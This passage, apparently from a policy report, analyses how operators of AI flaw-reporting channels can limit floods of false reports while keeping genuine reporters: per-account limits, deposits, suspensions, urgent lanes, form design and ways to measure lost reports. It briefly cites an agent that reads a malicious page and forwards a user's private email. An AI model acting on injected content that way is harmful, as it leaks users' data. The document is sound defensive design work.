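Genuine reports start to go unread when the attacker has more than (*R* − *G*) / *L* accounts, where *R* is the number of reports that reviewers can read in a day, *G* is the number of genuine reports filed in a day and *L* is the daily limit per account. If reviewers have time for 20 reports a day beyond the genuine ones, the attacker needs more than 20 accounts when the limit is one report a day, and more than four when it is five.

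Hiring more reviewers is a poor substitute for a limit. The operator would need more than four times as many reviewers to read 105 reports a day, and the attacker could double the number of reports it files by adding another 100 accounts. O'Hare and Shepherd would add capacity by paying outside testers to verify reports, but their design pays the testers even when a report is false, so a flood of false reports would also cost the operator money.

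### What to count

Operators usually limit the number of reports per account because they already have a list of accounts, but an attacker can easily create many accounts. Alternatives to per-account limits are harder to evade and harm different people.

| What the operator limits | What it stops | How an attacker gets round it | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per account | A flood from a few accounts | Opens more accounts | Researchers who find many failures at once |
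| Reports per device | Many accounts on one phone or computer | Rents devices or imitates new ones | Families, and people who use a library computer |
| Reports per verified person | One person with many accounts | Recruits real people | Whistleblowers, and people without identity papers |
| Full checks per alleged cause | Thousands of copies of one claim | Invents many different claims | People whose true report looks like a false one |
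| Payments per period | Bounty farming | Has a motive other than money | Prolific honest testers |

Verifying identity is the strongest of these measures against a lone attacker. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues that rate limits don't hold unless the platform knows who is submitting. In 2026 Bugcrowd made identity checks mandatory, alongside submission limits, CAPTCHA tests meant to keep out automated programs, and bans for farming. But the internet office in eastern China had nearly 100 real people in its chat group, so it could still have filed nearly 100 reports under a limit of one per verified person. Mandatory identity checks also exclude people who want to report anonymously, such as an engineer reporting her own employer.

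An operator that sets a limit per alleged cause should accept every report and limit only how many get a full check. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, a set of rules for blockchain software, treats reports with the same root cause as duplicates, even if the flaw appears in several places, and rewards only the earliest. That is reasonable for payments, but if a safety channel also refused to accept the later reports, an attacker could file a vague false report about a real failure and block reports from everyone who had seen it.

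People can still report flaws when payments are limited. Under the policy in *Raising the bar*, GitHub gives company merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead to a fix but demonstrate no significant security impact. GitHub also narrows what counts as a flaw by generally treating prompt injection as the user's own responsibility when the user chose to give the AI tool the content containing it. A user whose agent read a malicious page and forwarded her private email might have no valid report under that rule. An AI developer that copied the rule would have fewer reports to review, but would learn less about one of the main ways agents fail.

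### A researcher who finds twenty failures in a week

If each source can file only one report a day, a researcher who finds 20 failures in a medical chatbot needs 20 days to report them all. Patients could encounter the last failure for almost three weeks before the operator learns of it.

The operator could raise her limit as reviewers confirm her reports. If the limit doubles each time they confirm a day's reports, she can file one, two, four and eight reports on the first four days and the remaining five on the fifth. This works only if reviewers check her reports as fast as she files them. The operator could also let people save up unused reports from earlier days, but attackers would do the same with accounts they had opened months earlier.

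She could instead put all twenty failures in one message, much like the email to curl that claimed 45 vulnerabilities. The limit therefore has to count claims, because a limit on messages would be easy to evade. For a long list, reviewers can check three claims at random before deciding whether to queue the rest. If half of the twenty were false, all three would pass only about 11% of the time.

How often a limit blocks an honest reporter probably depends on how long the programme has been running. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a bounded number of bugs in any one programme. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. Afterwards the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch,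 so the rate in week ten was about 40% of the rate in week one. A few programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

A limit that is harmless in a quiet month may therefore block good reports just after a launch. An AI operator could loosen the limit for the first few weeks after releasing a new model, but forged reports are also hardest to spot then. The comparison with software bugs is imperfect because jailbreaks don't run out as bugs do, so a skilled tester might keep hitting the limit all year.

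### What HackerOne's limits achieved

HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* gives some of the figures needed to judge the company's limits. When HackerOne tightened them in 2016, customers were rejecting 28% of reports as spam or "not applicable", and 10% of reporters had sent half of those. If the tighter limits had stopped every bad report from those reporters and nothing else, the share of bad reports would have fallen to about 16%.

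HackerOne gave no figure for invalid reports after the change. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) credits the new limits and the minimum Signal with reducing invalid reports to around 25%. However, it cites HackerOne's announcement, where 28% is the level before the change. The paper gives a figure of 54% for the period before HackerOne began its campaign against bad reports, but the fall from that level came at least partly from earlier measures such as reputation scores. The effect of the limits alone is unknown.

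The older version of the limiter allowed a person either many reports or only a few a day, depending on their reputation. The updated version adjusted the allowance as their results changed. HackerOne now also lets a programme limit each person to two open trial reports at a time, or even one. Unlike a daily limit, a limit on open reports stops a backlog from growing while reviewers are away. But if reviewers are slow, an honest reporter may have to wait for a decision before she can file again.

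If a trial report duplicates a valid one that nobody had made public, HackerOne also gives the sender one trial report back. Without this rule, someone who found a real flaw a day too late would use up a trial report meant to test their ability.

### Making it worthwhile to check first

A limit reduces the number of reports, but doesn't necessarily make people more careful about what they send. Laszka and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. In the model, a tester spends *t* hours looking for flaws and *v* hours checking whether they are real. The search turns up *D*(*t*) suspected flaws, of which a share *φ* are real, and the checking settles *I*(*v*) of them. The tester files everything that checking has confirmed and everything left unchecked, which gives

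valid reports = *φD*(*t*)

invalid reports = (1 − *φ*)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*))

With a bounty of *b* for each valid report and time worth *W* an hour, the tester earns

*bφD*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Here, checking a report only reduces the tester's earnings, so a tester who cares only about money won't do it. The burden falls on the organisation, which has to read every report.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. The organisation can require a minimum share of valid reports, limit the number of reports, or deduct a fixed sum from the tester's earnings for each invalid report. In their numerical example, 20% of suspected flaws are real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of reading one. They first assumed that all testers were equally good at checking, then added a second group who were worse at it.

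| Policy | Organisation's gain when testers are alike | Gain with two kinds of tester |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group of testers because each one can stop when another hour of checking would save less in deductions than the hour is worth to them. A single accuracy requirement makes poor checkers waste time or give up.

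The limit on reports is also the easiest to get wrong. Identical testers in the paper's example file 1.42 reports in the model's units if nothing restrains them, and the best limit is 0.2. By the paper's formulas, a limit of 0.1 would leave the organisation at least 17% worse off than no limit, because people have less reason to look for flaws they can't report.

These results come from a calculation, not from a real programme, although Laszka and colleagues say that other reasonable numbers gave similar results. The model doesn't include attackers with a hundred accounts or a queue in which a genuine report can get lost. It also predicts that nobody will report anything when the bounty is zero, which is plainly wrong for a safety channel. So it is useful for designing a bounty, but of little use for understanding people who report a danger because it worries them.

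### Deposits

A deposit has much the same effect as the deduction. If a reporter loses a stake *d* whenever reviewers reject a report, the expected gain from filing becomes

*pB* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d*

If a report costs $1 to file and has a 5% chance of winning $500, a $30 deposit turns the farmer's average gain of $24 per report into a loss of $4.50. Any deposit above about $25 makes farming unprofitable. A skilled tester with a 60% chance of success forfeits an average of $12 in deposits per report, which a good bounty easily covers.

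An unpaid reporter can lose money by filing a report but can't earn any. Even someone who reports in good faith and is right nine times in ten would have to put down a $30 deposit each time and would lose an average of $3 per report.

Deposits are already used, mainly in programmes for blockchain software, where most testers are used to paying online. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, which the reporter forfeits if the report is invalid or spam. In the example above, that deposit would cut the farmer's gain to 25 cents. Reporters can appeal against a verdict, which is a sensible safeguard because a reviewer's mistake could cost them money.

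Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a more lenient scheme. Each programme sets its own deposit, and reporters get it back even if they are wrong, provided the report was a legitimate attempt. Cantina keeps the deposit for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, exaggerated severity and repeated abuse. Many honest reporters therefore get their money back, but someone has to judge how much effort went into a report. AI use is also an unreliable sign of a bad report, because good reporters use AI too.

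The Ethereum Foundation charges a small, non-refundable fee in ether, the network's currency. The sender "burns" (destroys) the ether, so the foundation doesn't profit from rejecting reports, whereas a dishonest programme could collect ordinary fees without ever paying a bounty. A reader commenting on Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity for the same reason.

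A small fee does little to deter bad reports when the prize is very large. The *Bug bounty* page on ethereum.org offers up to $1,000,000 for a critical flaw. If the burn and other costs came to $6 per report, a farmer would break even with one such success in about 167,000 attempts. The foundation therefore relies heavily on requiring a working demonstration, and discards reports without one. It warns on its submission form that replies may be slow because of a large increase in reports, but it's unclear from this how many more it would receive without the fee.

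None of these programmes appears to have published how many false or genuine reports its charge prevented. Running a deposit scheme also takes work. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg lists international payments, refunds and disputes with card companies among his reasons for not charging curl's reporters, though he doesn't rule out charging them later.

If operators of AI safety reporting channels require a deposit at all, they should require it only for the paid bounty and keep the unpaid channel free. They should return the deposit when a reporter makes an honest mistake.

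### Suspending people who keep filing false reports

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a legal model for suspensions. After a warning, online platforms must stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. They must judge each case separately, considering the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, the seriousness of the misuse and, where the platform can tell, the person's intent. They must also explain their suspension policy in their terms and conditions.

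The article concerns platforms that host users' content, so it won't usually cover an AI developer's safety channel, but its rules would work well there too. Suspending the processing of someone's notices is milder than closing their account, since they can keep using the product. Considering the share of reports that are baseless, as well as the number, protects a researcher with eight baseless reports out of twenty from being treated like someone whose eight reports were all baseless.

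The Act's preamble reserves "manifestly unfounded" for notices that a layperson could recognise as baseless without real analysis. The fake HTTP/3 report to curl would probably not have met that standard, because it took an expert to notice that the code didn't exist. The standard protects people from suspension for complicated mistakes, but it may also let a forger who writes convincingly avoid suspension for a long time.

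HackerOne's 90-day pause after three unsuccessful trial reports is simpler because it starts automatically, without anyone having to judge intent. The drawback is that nobody considers the circumstances. An AI operator could use an automatic limit for routine cases and require a person to approve any longer limit, with a warning first and a set end date.

Suspending accounts is a weak defense when new ones are free, and Stenberg regarded bans at curl as a rather toothless threat. In the queue example, if the operator suspends an account after three baseless reports, reviewers must read 300 reports to suspend all 100 accounts. At 24 reports a day, that takes nearly two weeks, and the attacker may have another 100 accounts by then.

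### A reserved lane for urgent reports

Limits and suspensions can delay urgent warnings. A researcher may already have filed her one report for the day when she finds a much worse problem. The operator can exempt urgent reports from the usual limit and reserve some of the reviewers' time for them.

An attacker will then mark everything as urgent. Suppose the operator reserves six of the 24 daily places for urgent reports, and one of the five genuine reports is urgent. If the attacker marks all 100 false reports as urgent, 101 reports compete for six places. The other 95 join the four remaining genuine reports in the ordinary queue, where reviewers have time for 18 of the 99. The genuine urgent report has about a 23% chance of being read that day, the same as if no places were reserved.

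Reports in the lane therefore need a quick screening before the full check. If a reporter links to the conversation, software can confirm within seconds that it exists and contains the reported answer. This removes most fabricated reports, though staged ones will get through. Someone who reports a stolen model or a silenced colleague has no conversation to link to, so a person has to read those claims. At two minutes each, screening 101 reports takes about three hours and twenty minutes. If a full check takes 20 minutes, screening uses the time of ten full checks, which is a large share of the time available but leaves enough for 14.

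Each source should also have a separate allowance for urgent reports, perhaps one a week, with more if reviewers confirm the first. If someone repeatedly marks trivial complaints as urgent, the operator can stop them from using that label for a month and still accept their ordinary reports. Cantina's penalty for exaggerated severity would be too harsh here, because a parent whose child has just received dangerous advice from a chatbot will naturally call it an emergency.

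## Measuring how many genuine reporters the defences deter

Suppose an operator requires reporters to create an account and confirm a phone number. The next year it receives 775 reports instead of 10,000. It can see that most of the spam has gone, but it has no record of the people who saw the phone number requirement and closed the page.

In this example, 500 of the original 10,000 reports were genuine, with 300 from experienced testers and 200 from ordinary users. The rule keeps out 95% of false reports, but it also turns away 10% of the genuine reports from testers and 85% of those from ordinary users.

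| | Genuine, from testers | Genuine, from ordinary users | False | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 300 | 200 | 9,500 | 5% |
| After the rule | 270 | 30 | 475 | 39% |

The rule looks successful in the operator's figures because the share of reports that are genuine rises from 5% to 39%. If staff had counted 500 genuine reports the year before, they would notice the drop to 300, but a better model or a year with fewer incidents could also explain the drop.

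The rule loses 40% of genuine reports overall. Reporters are more likely to give up if they are filing for the first time, expect no payment, have no technical training, write in a foreign language or fear for their jobs. These reporters may also have seen failures that testers miss. For example, a tester hunting for jailbreaks in English is unlikely to discover that a chatbot gives wrong doses in Bengali.

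### What twelve reporting forms demand

A long form can deter people before any reviewer is involved. The twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed differ widely in how much information reporters are asked for.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bounty on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
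| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | 7 | 29 | No |
| Google, AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

The number of required fields is only a rough guide to how many people a form puts off. A frightened employee might prefer CERT's 13 fields, which she can fill in anonymously, to the four on OpenAI's bounty form. The number also doesn't account for people who never reach a form. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some were unsure whether they could stay anonymous or what would happen to their report.

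Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about a better form for reporting flaws. The experts saw early versions and answered written questions, and security researchers tried filing reports about real flaws they had found. Reporters wanted a simpler form and warned that too many required fields would reduce submissions. Recipients wanted more information to sort reports faster. For example, they considered it critical to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT and Google asked reporters for this.

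FLARE-AI, the reporting system that came out of this work, requires six fields and offers up to 30. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what the reporter sees next, so questions about attackers appear only when an attack is plausible.

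Several smaller changes should also keep people from giving up. Contact details became optional, and reporters who don't know which model they used can choose "unknown". The field "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the old label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

No one yet knows whether the new form brings in more genuine reports, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. The consultation included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and staff from other expert organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. It included no group of ordinary users, so the people most likely to abandon the form had little say in its design.

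FLARE-AI should also save reporters time once its routing works. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. However, Longpre and colleagues concede that people could abuse FLARE-AI, and it would save a forger just as much time. Twelve organisations that each receive a copy of one forged report might mistake the copies for independent complaints. Each report in FLARE-AI's format carries a unique identifier, so recipients can avoid this mistake by comparing identifiers before treating another organisation's report as confirmation.

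### Why people stop reporting

Most of the evidence on why people give up reporting comes from social media and software bug bounties. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups. Several said that they were less likely to flag again because platforms had ignored their flags or promised a reply that never came. One had learned to "pick and choose" what to flag. Another did not flag a post because she expected the platform to treat it as a matter of opinion.

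The effort of flagging also put people off. Some couldn't find a category that fitted what they had seen, and one wanted a single button with an optional comment. A few worried about who would see their details. One had received abusive private messages after criticising a post in public and then flagging it. When asked what would help, participants described something like parcel tracking, with a notice at each stage of the review.

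PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, a report written with the non-profit Meedan, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, journalists and other specialists. It describes reporting processes that take many steps but rarely let people explain why a message is abusive. A reviewer who doesn't know the context may reject a true complaint, which gives the person who reported the message another reason not to report again. One expert told Meedan that people who constantly feel they are wasting their time "are just going to stop reporting".

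Professional testers have similar complaints. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) asked 56 people who look for software flaws to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate those factors, and interviewed 24. Slow or missing replies were the biggest problem, followed by disappointing decisions. Two interviewees said they might keep a flaw to themselves to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope.

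From the ratings, Akgul and colleagues calculated a weight *π* for each problem. In their model, the probability that a tester rates problem *j* above problem *k* is

*π*ⱼ / (*π*ⱼ + *π*ₖ)

Poor responsiveness has a weight of 0.130 and legal threats 0.028, so a tester would rate poor responsiveness as the bigger problem about 82% of the time. An operator with limited money would probably keep more of these testers by answering them promptly than by hiring a lawyer to rewrite its terms.

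Both studies largely miss the people who gave up. Everyone Zhang and colleagues interviewed had flagged something in the past month, and Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't. Legal threats might rank higher among the people they kept away.

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, provides a little direct evidence from AI users, a few of whom described trying to report harm. One received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably attempted a jailbreak. Another left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised legitimate problems, and technical faults kept a third from posting a report. These few accounts, all from the users' side, don't show how common such treatment is. But honest reporters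 can expect a response like the Replika moderator's if moderators assume that strange output must be staged.

### When wikis began to require accounts

No operator of an AI reporting channel appears to have published counts of genuine reports from before and after it tightened a defence. curl's figures from before and after it ended its bounty don't show how many genuine reporters that change deterred, because AI tools were improving at the same time.

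The best comparison comes from wikis, which their readers can edit. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, examined 136 Fandom wikis that suddenly made people log in before contributing. The change slightly increased new accounts and kept out a large part of the low-quality contributions, but most of the contributions it deterred were of higher quality. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia page that summarises such studies, describes an earlier presentation of the Fandom data and puts the loss of good contributions at 20–40%.

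People who already had accounts contributed less too. In a blog post about the study, the Community Data Science Collective explains that edits made without an account, many of them poor, seem to have prompted regular members to contribute. A private reporting channel would probably not lose reports this way, since reporters can't see each other's reports. A public incident database where readers add details to each other's entries might lose some.

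Most edits to a wiki are presumably good, so a rule can deter more good edits than bad ones even if it deters a larger share of the bad ones. Suppose a rule deters 30% of good contributions and 60% of bad ones. On a wiki where 80 of every 100 edits are good, it deters 24 good edits and 12 bad ones. In a reporting channel where five of every 100 reports are genuine, it deters 1.5 genuine reports and 57 false ones. The share of good contributions lost is therefore the more useful figure for a reporting channel. The 40% loss in the example at the start of this section is at the top of the range for wikis, though asking people for a phone number would probably deter more of them than asking them to log in.

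Even an optional request can deter people from contributing. The Wikimedia page also describes an experiment in which people about to edit were asked to register but could decline. New registrations rose by 200%, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people completed their edits, a loss that a count of registrations alone would have missed. When the page made it clearer that people could continue without registering, productivity fell by 15%.

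### Ways to estimate the loss

The easiest method is to count how many people abandon the form at each page. If 1,000 people start the form, 700 reach the request for their whole conversation, and only 350 continue past it, the operator should change that request first. Comparing abandonment rates across languages can also reveal a bad translation. But some of the people who leave are spammers or just curious, and the count misses people who never found the form. The operator should record only which page each person reached, because saving what an employee typed before she changed her mind would give people who learned of it good reason not to open the form.

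Auditors can plant test reports to find out how often reviewers reject genuine reports. They take failures that the operator's engineers have already confirmed, describe them as an ordinary user would, and send them from new accounts. If reviewers reject 12 of 40, the true rejection rate is probably between 18% and 45%. Also sending the same failures in expert language would show whether reviewers favour experts. A manager has to know which reports are tests, so that nobody changes a model or pays a bounty because of them. Test reports don't measure how many people never file, because auditors will file however unpleasant the form is.

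Each time an operator confirms a serious failure from the news, a lawsuit or an outside database, staff can also check whether anyone had reported it through the channel. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) could provide a list of incidents to check. It gathered 185 accounts of harm through a survey, with separate questions for parents, partners and others writing about someone else. With the participants' permission, a developer could find out how many had also contacted it, and ask the others why they hadn't. Failures that reach the news are usually dramatic, so this method is less useful for studying dull ones.

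The overlap between two channels gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither has heard about. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one channel has *a* distinct genuine failures, another has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*ab* / *m*

Suppose a developer knows of 60 failures from its own channel, an independent database lists 40 in the same products, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200. The two lists together contain 88 different failures, so an estimated 112 were reported to neither.

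This assumes that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. But an obvious failure is likely to reach both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. FLARE-AI would make this worse by sending the same report to both places. If it doubled the overlap to 24, the estimate would fall to 100 even though nobody had discovered or fixed anything. Staff should therefore leave out copies that share an identifier. The estimate also doesn't distinguish people whom the form deterred from people who never noticed that an answer was wrong.

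A randomised trial can measure how many genuine reporters a particular requirement deters. For example, the operator shows half of all visitors the current form and the other half a version that doesn't ask for a phone number, then counts the genuine reports from each. Reviewers must not know which version a report came from. If 5% of visitors file a genuine report without the phone number requirement and 3% do with it, the trial needs about 1,500 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small incident database may need years to get that many visitors, but could instead run a joint trial with other databases.

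The trial should count only genuine reports, or the easier form will look better just because it attracts spam. The trial misses people who never reach the form. To learn about them, the operator could survey a random sample of its users and ask whether they had seen a serious failure, whether they reported it and, if not, what stopped them.

### What a lost report costs

The rule in the example spares reviewers 9,225 of the 10,000 reports, which saves $461,250 at $50 a review, but it also loses 200 genuine reports. If 1% of those are grave, the operator misses two grave reports, so the rule saves money overall only if missing each one costs less than about $230,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of missing the other 198.

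For any rule, the break-even cost of missing a grave report is

*rc* / (*gl*)

where *r* is the number of reports the rule removes, *c* is the cost of a review, *l* is the number of genuine reports lost, and *g* is the share of those that are grave.

| Grave share of the lost reports | Grave reports lost | Break-even cost of missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | about $2.3 million |
| 1% | 2 | about $231,000 |
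| 5% | 10 | about $46,000 |

The grave share has the largest effect on the answer and is the hardest to know. The share among the reports an operator still receives could underestimate it if most of the lost reports come from patients and insiders, because their reports may well be grave more often than a tester's.

The loss is smaller when several people see the same failure, since one report may be enough. If three people see it and the rule deters each of them independently 40% of the time, all three stay silent only 6% of the time. If the three are ordinary users, each with an 85% chance of being deterred, all three stay silent 61% of the time. A failure with a single witness, such as a rare wrong answer or something that only one employee knows about, goes unreported whenever that person is deterred.

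The comparison also assumes that, without the rule, the operator would pay $500,000 to review everything. Suppose it can afford only 2,000 reviews. If staff pick them at random from the 10,000 reports, they find about 100 of the 500 genuine ones. With the rule, they can read all 775 reports and find 300 genuine ones. The operator finds more genuine reports with the rule unless it can afford more than 6,000 reviews.

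Ordinary users, however, do worse under the rule than under random sampling. A random sample of 2,000 reports would include about 40 of their 200 genuine ones, but only 30 get past the rule. An operator that adopts the rule could use some of its remaining 1,225 reviews to randomly sample reports from a second form that doesn't ask for an account. If that form receives the same mix of reports as the operator did before the rule, the operator would find about 61 genuine ones by using all 1,225 reviews there.

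### Making it easier to report honestly

Helping people file reports is the most direct way to reduce the loss. Suppose a telephone line and forms in several languages cut the number of genuine reports lost from 200 to 50 without letting in more false ones. Reviewing the extra 150 reports would cost $7,500. If 1% of them were grave, the operator would receive 1.5 more grave reports. If missing a grave report costs $230,000, the operator could spend over $300,000 on the help and still save money overall.

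Some people need someone else to report for them. PEN America found that few social media platforms let users ask allies to help with reporting, and recommends letting users authorise others to act for them. Reporting by others would be especially useful when a chatbot has fed a person's delusions, because that person may not believe anything is wrong. The form can ask relatives which details they saw themselves and which they heard from someone else, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake second-hand details for a lie.

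Giving reasons for rejection takes little work and addresses the most common complaint in these studies. PEN America proposes a page where people can see all their reports, the expected waiting time, the outcome, and whether a person or software made the decision. A reporter without an account could see the same page by entering a case number. Reviewers should explain what was wrong with the claim, such as a missing date or an answer that doesn't match the log. They shouldn't reveal which signs of coordination they noticed, because an attacker would avoid those signs next time.

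Appeals recover genuine reports that reviewers have wrongly rejected. Suppose reviewers reject 50 genuine reports and 9,000 false ones, and half of the genuine reporters and 2% of the false reporters appeal. At $50 each, the 205 appeals cost $10,250. If the second reviewer recognises four in five of the genuine reports appealed, the operator recovers 20 reports for about $510 each. Attackers could appeal every rejection, so each report should get only one appeal, and in a flood the operator may have to review only a random sample of appeals.

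The person who hears the appeal matters. Eight of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed were critical of the help they got from bounty platforms in disputes, and five were positive. Some suspected that platforms side with the companies that pay them, and a platform generally can't overrule a company's decision. An AI operator should give the appeal to someone who hasn't seen the first verdict, and for serious claims that person should come from outside the company. Appeals don't help people who never filed a report, and people whom reviewers have already treated as liars may not bother to appeal.

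Legal protection can encourage some people to report who otherwise wouldn't. Under a "safe harbour", a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Sixteen of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees called bug bounties without a safe harbour risky, and six wouldn't consider taking part. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which supports such protection, writes that AI researchers lack it and face other barriers. As a result, she says, many either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected developers. She doesn't say how many, and it is hard to tell whether fear of a lawsuit or not knowing where to report deterred them.

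A safe harbour places little burden on an honest company, since the company can exclude anyone who fabricates evidence. The company should also promise that a good-faith tester won't lose her account for the prompts she used. But it can't give her immunity from criminal law. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, even possessing or submitting the evidence can be illegal. Only one of the twelve systems in the survey, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on this. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Some of the child safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also suggested letting people file a separate report that names the model and the type of risk but contains none of the material.

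Penalties such as losing a deposit, standing or access to the channel deter honest people who fear making a mistake. An operator should therefore punish only proven deceit, for example when the log contradicts a transcript and the reporter has had a chance to explain. Some forgers will go unpunished, but their reports will still fail the check and change nothing. The reporting form should state that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake, because first-time reporters can't be expected to know that.
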